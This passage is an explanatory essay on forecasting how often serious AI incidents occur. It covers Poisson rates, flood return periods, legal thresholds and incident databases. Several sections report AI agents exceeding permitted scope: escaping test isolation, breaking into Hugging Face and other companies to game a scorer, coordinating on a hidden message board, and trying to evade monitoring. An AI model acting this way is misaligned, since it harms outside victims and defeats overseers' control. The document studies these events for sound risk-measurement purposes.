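# Estimating how often serious AI incidents occur, compared with forecasting when AI milestones arrive

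## Rates, return periods and dated forecasts

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or nearly causes harm, such as a driverless car striking a pedestrian or a software agent with too many permissions wiping a company's records. A serious incident is one above a stated threshold of harm, such as ten deaths or $1 billion in losses. Engineers have long estimated how often floods of a given size occur, and insurers do the same for losses. One can try to estimate the frequency of serious AI incidents in the same way, by counting past events, dividing by the opportunity for them to occur, and extrapolating. Most forecasting about AI instead involves naming a capability, such as doing a software engineer's whole job unaided, and estimating when it will first exist.

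Written out, the two kinds of forecast look like this:

- An AI system with capability X will exist by the end of 2030, with 50% probability.
- AI incidents that kill at least 100 people will occur at a rate of 0.05 per year.

The statement about capability X is a milestone forecast. A full milestone forecast is a probability distribution over the date the capability first arrives, and "50% by 2030" is one point on that distribution. The statement about deaths is a rate forecast. A rate is the expected number of events per unit of time or per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. A rate is meaningless without a threshold, because incidents that kill one person are far more common than incidents that kill 100. It also needs a counting rule. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,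 2026) lists as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

Rate questions about AI already appear on forecasting sites. Good Judgment Open asked its users to predict a 2026 OECD count of AI incidents and hazards in healthcare and biotechnology. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that monitors news reports of AI harm, had counted 103 from February to May 2025, up from 59 in the same months of 2024. These counts are broader than "incident" in the sense above because they include hazards, which are situations that could plausibly lead to harm.

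### From a rate to a probability

A rate is an average, so estimating the chance of an event in the next few years also requires a model of how events scatter around that average. The usual choice is the Poisson process. Durham University's *Poisson processes* gives the standard illustration of customers arriving at a service point. They arrive one at a time and at a constant average rate, and the number who arrive in one period is independent of the number in any other. Other common applications include insurance claims and the clicks of a Geiger counter. The forecaster must also know the rate, which textbooks take as given.

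The formula follows from cutting the T years into a great many short intervals. By the definition in *Basic Concepts of the Poisson Process*, the chance of one event in a very short interval is the rate times the interval's length, and the chance of two or more is negligible. So the chance of getting through one interval without an event is 1 minus that small number. The intervals are independent, so the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms, and as the intervals shrink the product approaches exp(−rate × T). What remains is the chance of at least one event:

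P(at least one event in T years) = 1 − exp(−rate × T)

A 1-in-20-year event has a rate of 0.05 per year. Over five years, the expected number of events is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%. The probability is lower than the expected number because about 2.6% of five-year periods contain two or more events, and these periods count more than once in the average. The difference is much larger over twenty years, when the expected number of events is 1 and the chance of at least one is 63%.

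The same formula turns a probability P over a period T into a rate: rate = −ln(1 − P) / T, where ln is the natural logarithm. Seismologists often map the ground shaking that a site has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. The rate is −ln(0.9) / 50, or about 0.0021 per year, which is one event in 475 years. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Return Periods* gives "475-year" as the usual shorthand for such ground motions.

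Rates from independent causes also add. If misuse of AI caused serious incidents at a rate of 0.03 per year and malfunctions caused them at 0.02, the two together would form a Poisson process with a rate of 0.05 per year. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier, 2025) applies this property to mixed flood records, such as those of rivers that flood from snowmelt in one season and rain in another.

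The formula's assumptions matter more than its simplicity suggests. Suppose that serious incidents always come in pairs, because each faulty model update hits two hospitals at once. If such updates occur at a rate of 0.025 per year, the incident rate is still 0.05 per year, but the chance of any incident within five years drops from 22% to 12%. Quiet periods become more common, and periods with incidents have more of them on average. Dell'Aira and colleagues observe that floods in arid regions also cluster, in wet years, and *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment* (2019) argues that return periods cannot convey the risk of a second flood soon after a large one.

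Events can also be more regular than a Poisson process allows. In a thought experiment from *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States*, a site has exactly one sizable earthquake every year. Its rate is 1 per year and the chance of an earthquake in any year is 100%, but a Poisson process with the same rate gives a 63% chance. Michael and Llenos (2022) conclude in *An efficient, analytic solution using order statistics for probabilistic seismic‐hazard assessment* that seismologists have to report probabilities when earthquakes depart from the Poisson model, because the difference isn't visible from the rate alone.

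The assumption of a known rate is probably the hardest to accept for AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09 per year. The average is 0.05, but the chance of at least one event in five years is 21%, slightly below the figure for a known rate of 0.05. The difference becomes larger as time passes. Ten years without an event would not change a forecast based on a known rate, but when the rate is uncertain they are evidence for the lower value, and the forecaster's average estimate should fall from 0.05 to about 0.035.

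### The 100-year flood

Flood engineers usually express a rate as a return period, which is one divided by the yearly rate of events at or above a given size. A rate of 0.05 per year is a return period of 20 years. The return level is the size that events reach or exceed on average once per return period. The US Geological Survey explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of a river whose 50-year flood is 10,000 cubic feet per second and whose 100-year flood is 15,000. In an invented AI example, the 5-year return level is an incident with 10 deaths and the 20-year return level is one with 100.

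The best-known return level is the 100-year flood. A flood of this size or greater has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The US government made it the basis of the National Flood Insurance Program in the 1960s because, according to *100-Year flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010), it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The Poisson formula with a rate of 0.01 per year also gives 26% after rounding.

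A return period is an average interval, but many people read it as a schedule. In a USGS example, the gaps between 10-year floods on the Embarras River in Illinois averaged about 10 years over a 98-year record but ranged from 4 to 28. *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (2017), by Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, tested the misreading on 243 students. Each read about an imaginary creek whose flood levels were labeled with return periods, yearly percentages or only letters. Some were told that the last flood at the 10-year level had happened the year before, and others that it had happened ten years before. Students who saw return periods rated a new flood as likelier after the ten-year gap, as though it were due. Those who saw only letters tended to rate it as likelier after the one-year gap, and the date of the last flood had the least effect on those who saw percentages. A second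 experiment with 803 people found the same pattern, with a stronger "flood is due" effect, according to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*. USGS now encourages people to say "1-percent annual exceedance probability" instead of "100-year flood".

A run of rare floods can also mean that the estimated rate was wrong. GFDRR's *A 100-year flood does not only happen once every 100 years* reports that Houston had 500-year floods three years in a row, and that the city revised its zoning rules to reflect changes in the surrounding drainage basins. For one point on one river, the probability of three such years in a row would be 1 in 125 million. The coincidence is less extreme for a large city with many streams, but an outdated rate is still the more natural explanation. Return levels are uncertain even when the drainage basin has not changed.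 For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS puts the 90% range for the 100-year flood at 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second.

Differences in how "return period" is used can cause trouble with frequent events. Dell'Aira and colleagues reserve the term for the average number of years until a year whose largest flood exceeds a given size, and they call one divided by the rate the "average recurrence interval". Walter Langbein's 1949 formula, which is the Poisson formula applied to a single year, connects the two. For a 1-in-20-year event, they differ by only half a year. For an event with a rate of 1 per year, the return period is 1.6 years and the average recurrence interval is 1 year, because the return period counts a year with three floods the same as a year with one.

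The American engineer Weston Fuller formulated the return period in 1914, according to a history by NIST, the US standards agency. Earlier engineers had estimated the largest flood to expect from the size of a river's drainage area. *Evolution of Methods for Evaluating the Occurrence of Floods* (Benson, 1962) points out that their formulas did not show how often such floods occur. That made them a poor basis for economic choices, since the most efficient bridge or culvert is often not one that can withstand the largest conceivable flood. Fuller (1914) reasoned that great floods are rare on any one river, but that some river has one every year, and that their past frequency is the best guide to the future. The mathematician Emil Gumbel developed the theory further, beginning with *The Return Period of Flood Flows* (Gumbel, 1941). His method treats each year's highest flow as the extreme of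 a large set of daily flows. It requires the strict assumption, quoted in a University of Colorado (2016) seminar, that neither the climate nor the river basin changes during the years of record or the years of the forecast.

Insurers need to estimate the size of losses as well as their frequency. In their basic model, the compound Poisson process, events arrive at some rate, each event's loss is drawn at random from a distribution, and the total loss is the sum. If events arrive at 0.05 per year and cost $2 billion on average, the expected loss is $100 million per year, although in most years the loss is zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this model in its analysis of the most advanced AI systems. The distribution of losses is hard to specify for these systems because doing so requires some knowledge of what could go wrong, and many possible harms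 have not yet happened or been thought of.

### Turning dates into rates and back

Forecasters can also treat the first serious incident as a milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the first AI incident with at least 100 deaths will occur between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. If such incidents occur at a constant rate over those four years, the rate is −ln(0.5) / 4, or about 0.17 per year, which is a return period of just under six years. The same rate implies a 16% chance of such an incident in 2027 alone.

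The rate behind a 50% forecast need not be constant. If the forecaster thinks 2029 is more dangerous than 2027, each year can have its own rate. Dividing the chance that the first incident comes in a given year by the chance that none has come before that year gives P, the chance of an incident that year if none has happened yet. In the invented forecast below, P for 2029 is 20% divided by 85%, or 23.5%, which the formula −ln(1 − P) converts to a rate of 0.27 per year.

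| Year | Chance that the first incident comes in this year | Chance of none before this year | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 2028 | 10% | 95% | 0.11 |
| 2029 | 20% | 85% | 0.27 |
| 2030 | 15% | 65% | 0.26 |

The four rates add up to 0.69, the same total as four years at the constant rate. When a rate changes over time, this total replaces rate × T in the Poisson formula.

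The reverse conversion turns a rate into a distribution over the date of the first event. At a constant rate of 0.05 per year from the start of 2027, the chance that the first event has happened reaches 10% in early 2029, 50% in late 2040 and 90% in early 2073. The average wait is 20 years, longer than the median of about 14, because a few very long waits pull the average up. The most likely single year for the first event is 2027, because the first event can happen in a later year only if every earlier year passed without one. People who forecast milestones, by contrast, tend to expect a capability to arrive after some years of further work, so the probability they assign to each year rises to a peak and then falls, which amounts to a rate that starts low and climbs.

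A rate and a date forecast for the first incident are interchangeable up to that incident, but only the rate covers later ones. A rate of 0.05 per year implies an expected 1.5 incidents over 30 years, though the first incident may change the rate if companies and governments respond to it. A capability such as X arrives only once. The same arithmetic can convert its date distribution into a yearly rate, but there are no repeated arrivals to check that rate against.

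Comparing forecasts of incident rates with forecasts of milestone dates means asking which kind people can make more reliably with the records and methods they have, and which helps more with a given decision, such as pricing an insurance policy or choosing when a new safety rule should take effect. The quantity that is easier to forecast may not be the one the decision requires.

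## What counts as one serious incident

An estimate of how often serious AI incidents occur depends on the severity threshold, the causal link required between AI and harm, and the unit of counting. Suppose a faulty update to an AI triage system leads doctors at two hospitals to send home patients who needed treatment, and three of those patients die. Counting by deaths gives three incidents, counting by hospitals gives two, and counting by updates gives one. The count is zero if the threshold is ten deaths, or if the counting rule excludes harm that came about through a doctor's decision.

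### Thresholds in law and policy

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires an "AI incident" to involve actual harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights. An incident can be of any size, but a "serious AI incident" requires a death or comparably serious harm. The OECD classes near misses as "AI hazards", so its "incident" is narrower than the sense used so far. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

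The European Union's AI Act has almost the same definition of a serious incident as the OECD. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm to health can include a condition that requires a hospital stay. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Read literally, that would cover a ruined laptop, although the guidance also lists factors such as the effect on people's livelihoods.

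Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU must report serious incidents under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. They usually have up to 15 days, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but it may produce few reports for some time. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which gives the Act's timetable as amended in July 2026, the rules on which systems are high-risk apply only from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, a count of Article 73 reports will leave out deaths caused by AI medical devices, because the article requires makers of those devices to report only violations of fundamental rights.

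American state laws on the most advanced models use much higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk but also a single injury caused by loss of control of a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it.

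New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed it with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought its definitions close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| Definition | Smallest qualifying harm to people | Smallest qualifying harm to property |
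|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Any injury | Any harm |
| OECD serious incident | One death or serious harm to health | "Serious" harm, with no figure |
| EU serious incident (draft guidance) | One death or serious harm to health, such as a hospital stay | Loss of intended use, and damage above 5% of the purchase price |
| California catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
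| New York critical harm, as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion |

A forecast of "serious AI incidents" could therefore refer to something that happens every week or to something that has never happened.

### The link between AI and harm

The European and OECD definitions cover harm that AI leads to "directly or indirectly". The European Commission proposes a counterfactual test, under which a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the harm to the patient counts. The deaths in the triage example would meet this test.

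The two definitions differ on misuse. The OECD includes harm from intentional misuse and from uses the developer never intended. The Commission's draft covers only intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam that general-purpose AI helped to carry out. The scam is an incident under the OECD definition, which treats financial loss as harm to property. Under the Commission's draft, its status would depend on whether the fraud was a reasonably foreseeable misuse and whether the system was high-risk. California requires the model to have "materially contributed" to the harm, and excludes risks from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

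Whether a count includes misuse affects its trend as well as its level. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reports from a public incident database, the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A count that includes misuse will therefore have grown faster over those years than one that leaves it out.

The tracker also rates the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm, where a rating of 4 or more means severe or catastrophic harm. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described an earlier version with ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and harm to democratic norms. A language model summarizes the reports on an incident and identifies the harms. It then rates them in a separate step, using only the structured summary, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors.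 Mylius does not claim that the same rating is equally bad in every category, so a count of incidents rated 4 or more in any category combines harms that have no common scale.

In spot checks, about 20% of incidents may have had ratings one or two points away from a human evaluator's. Such errors tend to inflate the count of severe incidents, because mild incidents usually outnumber severe ones. Suppose 1,000 incidents belong at level 3 and 100 at level 4, the severe level. If the model rates 10% of the first group too high and 10% of the second too low, 100 incidents move up and 10 move down, so the count of severe incidents is 190 instead of 100.

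### One break-in or 700

The choice of what to count as one incident matters most when many AI agents act together. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

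OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examine the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had built inside a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and Hugging Face's data seemed likely to hold clues to how the scorer worked.

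OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to count episodes instead of agents. OpenAI describes at least four:

- On May 26, agents in an unrelated training or research task used Hugging Face access tokens that they had found exposed online, and set up a small web application on the platform.
- From June 26 to July 4, agents took administrator control of the package store and eventually caused it to crash.
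- From July 8 to July 13, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the package store and broke into Hugging Face's servers.
- On July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Only the third episode involved breaking into Hugging Face's production servers, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) treats it as one intrusion by one "autonomous AI agent system". Whether the other episodes are separate incidents is debatable. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in. But the agents of July 19 regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind, so one could count their attack as a continuation.

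Counting by victim gives another total. Besides Hugging Face, the agents got into four accounts on four other services, according to an update by OpenAI (2026). They used two of the accounts in the attack and only read from the other two. If each account had a different owner, there were five outside victims, or six victims including OpenAI.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 |
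| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Victims, including account holders and OpenAI | 6 |
| Episodes, May to July | 4 |
| Break-ins to Hugging Face's production servers | 1 |

The episode is the best of these units for estimating a rate. The Poisson formula assumes that events occur independently, and the agents' decisions were far from independent. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. A forecaster who entered 700 events would treat one coordinated attack as 700 separate pieces of evidence. The number of agents is still useful as a measure of the episode's size. The number of victims also matters to insurers, because an insurer that covered all of them could face several claims from one cause, which the industry calls accumulation.

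### Four intrusions with a shared cause

The break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. By September the company had found a fourth incident. In each case the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. The test environments, all built by the same outside partner, were connected to the internet by mistake.

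According to Anthropic, the four incidents comprised seven test runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same company, which shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and then broke into an unrelated company's application. The fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, although Anthropic disclosed it last. A count by date of disclosure would put all four incidents in the same quarter.

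These four events could count as four incidents, or as one if a single misconfiguration caused them all. If they are one company's record for a year and nothing changes, the chance of at least one more incident within six months is 86% if we count four and 39% if we count one.

There is a good case for counting the intrusions as one incident, because the same partner built all four environments with the same kind of fault, and Anthropic believes that none of the intrusions would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. But the fault alone was not enough to cause an intrusion. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found intrusions in six of them. The models also responded differently. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company and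 carried on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorized actions.

Treating the open connection as exposure and the intrusions as incidents seems more accurate. Counting the four runs against one company as one incident gives four incidents in total, but these provide less information than four unrelated incidents would. Closing the connection should lower the future rate by removing opportunities to intrude, but it would not show that the models have become less likely to intrude when they can.

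### Near misses and the accident triangle

Whether an event is a near miss depends on the threshold. The Hugging Face break-in is an incident if the definition includes any harm to property, but at most a near miss if the threshold is more than 50 deaths. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Scales based on harm do not help much in ranking such events. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) instead plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope and how much it did to avoid detection.

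Near misses appeal to forecasters because they are more common than disasters. If the ratio between the two were fixed, forecasters could estimate the number of disasters by dividing the number of near misses by that ratio. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed such a ratio in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers came to know this as the accident triangle. In 1969 Frank Bird analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and instead found 600 near misses and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury. His near-miss figure came from interviews with workers.

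Critics dispute both the data and the inference. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out in 2011 that Heinrich's original records are not available to check, and argued that many severe injuries have different causes from common minor ones. A factory can prevent hundreds of cut fingers without making a boiler explosion any less likely. Saloniemi and Oksanen found in 1998 that rates of fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction were negatively correlated. Underreporting might explain part of that result, but it would make a forecast based on reported accidents just as unreliable.

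The best evidence for the triangle comes from mining. A 2018 study by Yorio and Moore covered more than 25,000 American workplaces over 13 years. Those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later, and the association was weaker for milder incidents. However, the triangular pattern depended on how the researchers grouped incidents by severity. Together, these studies support using near misses as a warning sign at comparable workplaces, but not applying a ratio from one industry to another, let alone from factories to AI.

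For AI, the ratio would also depend on how hard companies look, because a company that searches more transcripts will find more near misses for the same number of disasters. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own records, and neither of the two victims it had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. Near misses in hacking tests are also unlikely to be much use for estimating deaths from faulty triage software.

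Unlike mine operators, AI developers can rerun a near miss. Anthropic restarted its research model from points in the incident transcript to see what else it might have done. The model had stopped its attack in the original run, but it kept going in most of the reruns.

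## Incident records and what they miss

An AI incident enters a public record only if someone notices it, someone reports it and the record's keepers add it. The number of entries is therefore the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that an incident gets through all three steps. If that chance rises from 20% to 31%, the count rises by 55% even if incidents are no more frequent. The yearly count in the best-known record, the AI Incident Database, rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Either more frequent incidents or more thorough reporting could explain that increase.

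### Four public records

Booth (2026), in TIME, described the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Anyone can submit a report, and the database groups all reports about one event under a single numbered incident. It includes near misses and has no minimum severity. Entries from mid-2026 range from a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, reportedly involving an AI targeting system, to software that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona.

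Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the security blog RockCyber. These totals may still change because the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out. There is no official total for 2026, but the entry numbers give a rough idea. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new entries for the three months to the end of January, ending with incident 1361. Atherton's May-to-July roundup reported 148. Around September 20, the newest entry on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was incident 1697, or about 336 entries since the start of February.

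At least 47 of the 148 entries from May to July are about incidents dated before 2026, including one from 2020.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. Its software takes news articles from the Event Registry service and groups those about the same event. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 reports per month for 2025, which adds up to roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for that year. The gap is partly because the OECD counts hazards as well as incidents. The OECD observes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

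The Loss of Control Observatory looks for cases where AI systems escape or resist human control. Its count nearly doubled from June to July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. Publicity about the break-in may have led more people to look for such behavior, so the increase is weak evidence that the behavior became more common.

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have done so. Its maintainers grade the evidence for each attack, rating 146 of the 289 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. One announcement can add several entries. For example, all five attacks listed for February 2024 come from a single OpenAI disclosure about hacking groups that used ChatGPT.

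| Record | What it counts | Recent counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents and near misses in the news | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025, about 336 new entries from February 1 to September 20, 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | About 330 per month in 2025, 435 in January 2026 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | AI systems escaping or resisting control | 158 in June 2026, 306 in July 2026 |
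| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Reported cyberattacks that used AI | 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025, 177 in 2026 up to November 17 |

The share of each type of incident in a record can be more informative than the total. In the hacking list, the AI carried out some or all of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 16% of those from 2025 and 45% of those from 2026. If security firms had just published more reports of every kind, the total would have grown but the shares would have stayed the same. The shares could still mislead if firms prefer to write about attacks in which the AI acted alone, since these make better stories.

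### Checking the news against collision reports

Driverless cars are a rare case in which a news-based record can be checked against a mandatory one. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the monthly number of these collision reports with the monthly number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while California received as many as 22 collision reports.

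The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. Correlation measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for, which here is only 1.5%.

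News reports come out after collisions, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The best shift, two months, raised the correlation to 0.199, but no shift produced a statistically significant result.

A second comparison used categories. The researchers sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of its count. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of the months, or 13 out of 85. Some of these matches would happen by luck. If one series spent 20% of its months in a phase and the other spent 30%, they would coincide there in about 6% of months by chance, and adding up such products over all six phases gave 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

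kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A kappa of 0.062 corresponds to about five more matching months than chance would produce.

The test was a somewhat harsh measure of the database. The database had no driverless-car incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the collision reports never entered, so the two series could have agreed in at most 46% of months. The two series also cover different things. The study's 75 driverless-car incidents include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a 2017 case involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, neither of which would appear in California's collision reports.

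Even so, the database could suggest the wrong trend. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Its collision reports, which had numbered six to eight a month, fell to nearly zero. But the database's count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to extra press coverage. The increase could easily have been due to chance, but a forecaster who relied on the news would have missed the drop in collision reports.

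Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can learn more from the database than these statistics show. They excluded incidents outside California and those involving Teslas, in which a human was supervising the car. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so large changes in the number of incidents come from changes in how much the cars drive. On that assumption, they identified three turning points in the remaining reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016; Cruise's expansion in California, marked by a crash in June 2022; and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

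According to the conference abstract by Abraham and colleagues, expert reading recovers boundaries that the statistics miss. The evidence for this is thin, because the expert readers were the researchers themselves, who also had the collision reports. An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts placed breaks in those reports at December 2021 and August 2023, several months from the dates the experts chose. Expert reading can also suggest when a rate changed, but not what the rate was, which would require a complete count and the number of miles driven.

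### What the law leaves out

Mandatory reports miss incidents that the reporting rules don't cover. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU. The public learned of this and similar break-ins from AI companies, hacked organizations, independent researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

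Companies listed on US stock exchanges have a separate duty to tell investors about events that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how many AI incidents appear in the resulting filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and kept the 307 they could link to one of 21 US-listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, organizations they could not confidently identify, or unnamed people and groups. For each remaining incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

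Companies specifically disclosed only 4 of the 307 incidents in their filings. For 3 more, the company mentioned a related legal consequence without identifying the incident. For 278 of the other 300, the filings contained general language about AI risks, which doesn't help in counting incidents. The few disclosures mostly concerned formal legal action or large costs, such as reported losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise.

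Severity made little difference to whether companies disclosed an incident. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 incidents in the study's most severe group. Chincholikar and Chawla do not conclude that the companies broke the law, because an incident can harm people without being important to investors. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, and few single incidents would noticeably affect the finances of companies that large.

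### Counts rise when people look

Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, says reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election led him to look through the country's local news and then work backward in time. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country.

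The same thing happened on a larger scale with AI agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Independent researchers also searched public websites for traces of OpenAI's agents, which didn't require access to OpenAI's records. Fortune (2026) reported that they found nearly 30 edits, made between May and July, to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They also found over 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites in which agents worked together on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

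The largest figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills 2026), an Axios report of September 26. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples included escaping a test environment, hijacking a website, setting up a message board and trying to get around monitoring. The figure includes both internal tests and real-world use, and both failed and successful attempts. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehavior.

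Most of these episodes are not known to have caused any real-world harm. Mills doesn't say how many did, but the recent disclosures she mentions include a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. Many of the episodes would therefore not count as incidents under the definition used here, and few of the rest would count as serious under any of the thresholds in the previous section.

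Counts in the tens of thousands are unsurprising, because companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on an adversarial test that it could not solve any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts. "Tens of thousands" is hard to use in a forecast without knowing how many runs the investigators searched. Anthropic's earlier finding of intrusions in six of 141,006 runs is more useful, because the company reviewed a defined set of runs.

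Thorough searches are expensive. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* that OpenAI's review of its agents' unauthorized access covers 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day. Small developers could not pay for such a review, and open models that people run on their own computers may leave no central record to search. Matias and Zhang argue that this is one reason open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting.

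### Correcting for late reports

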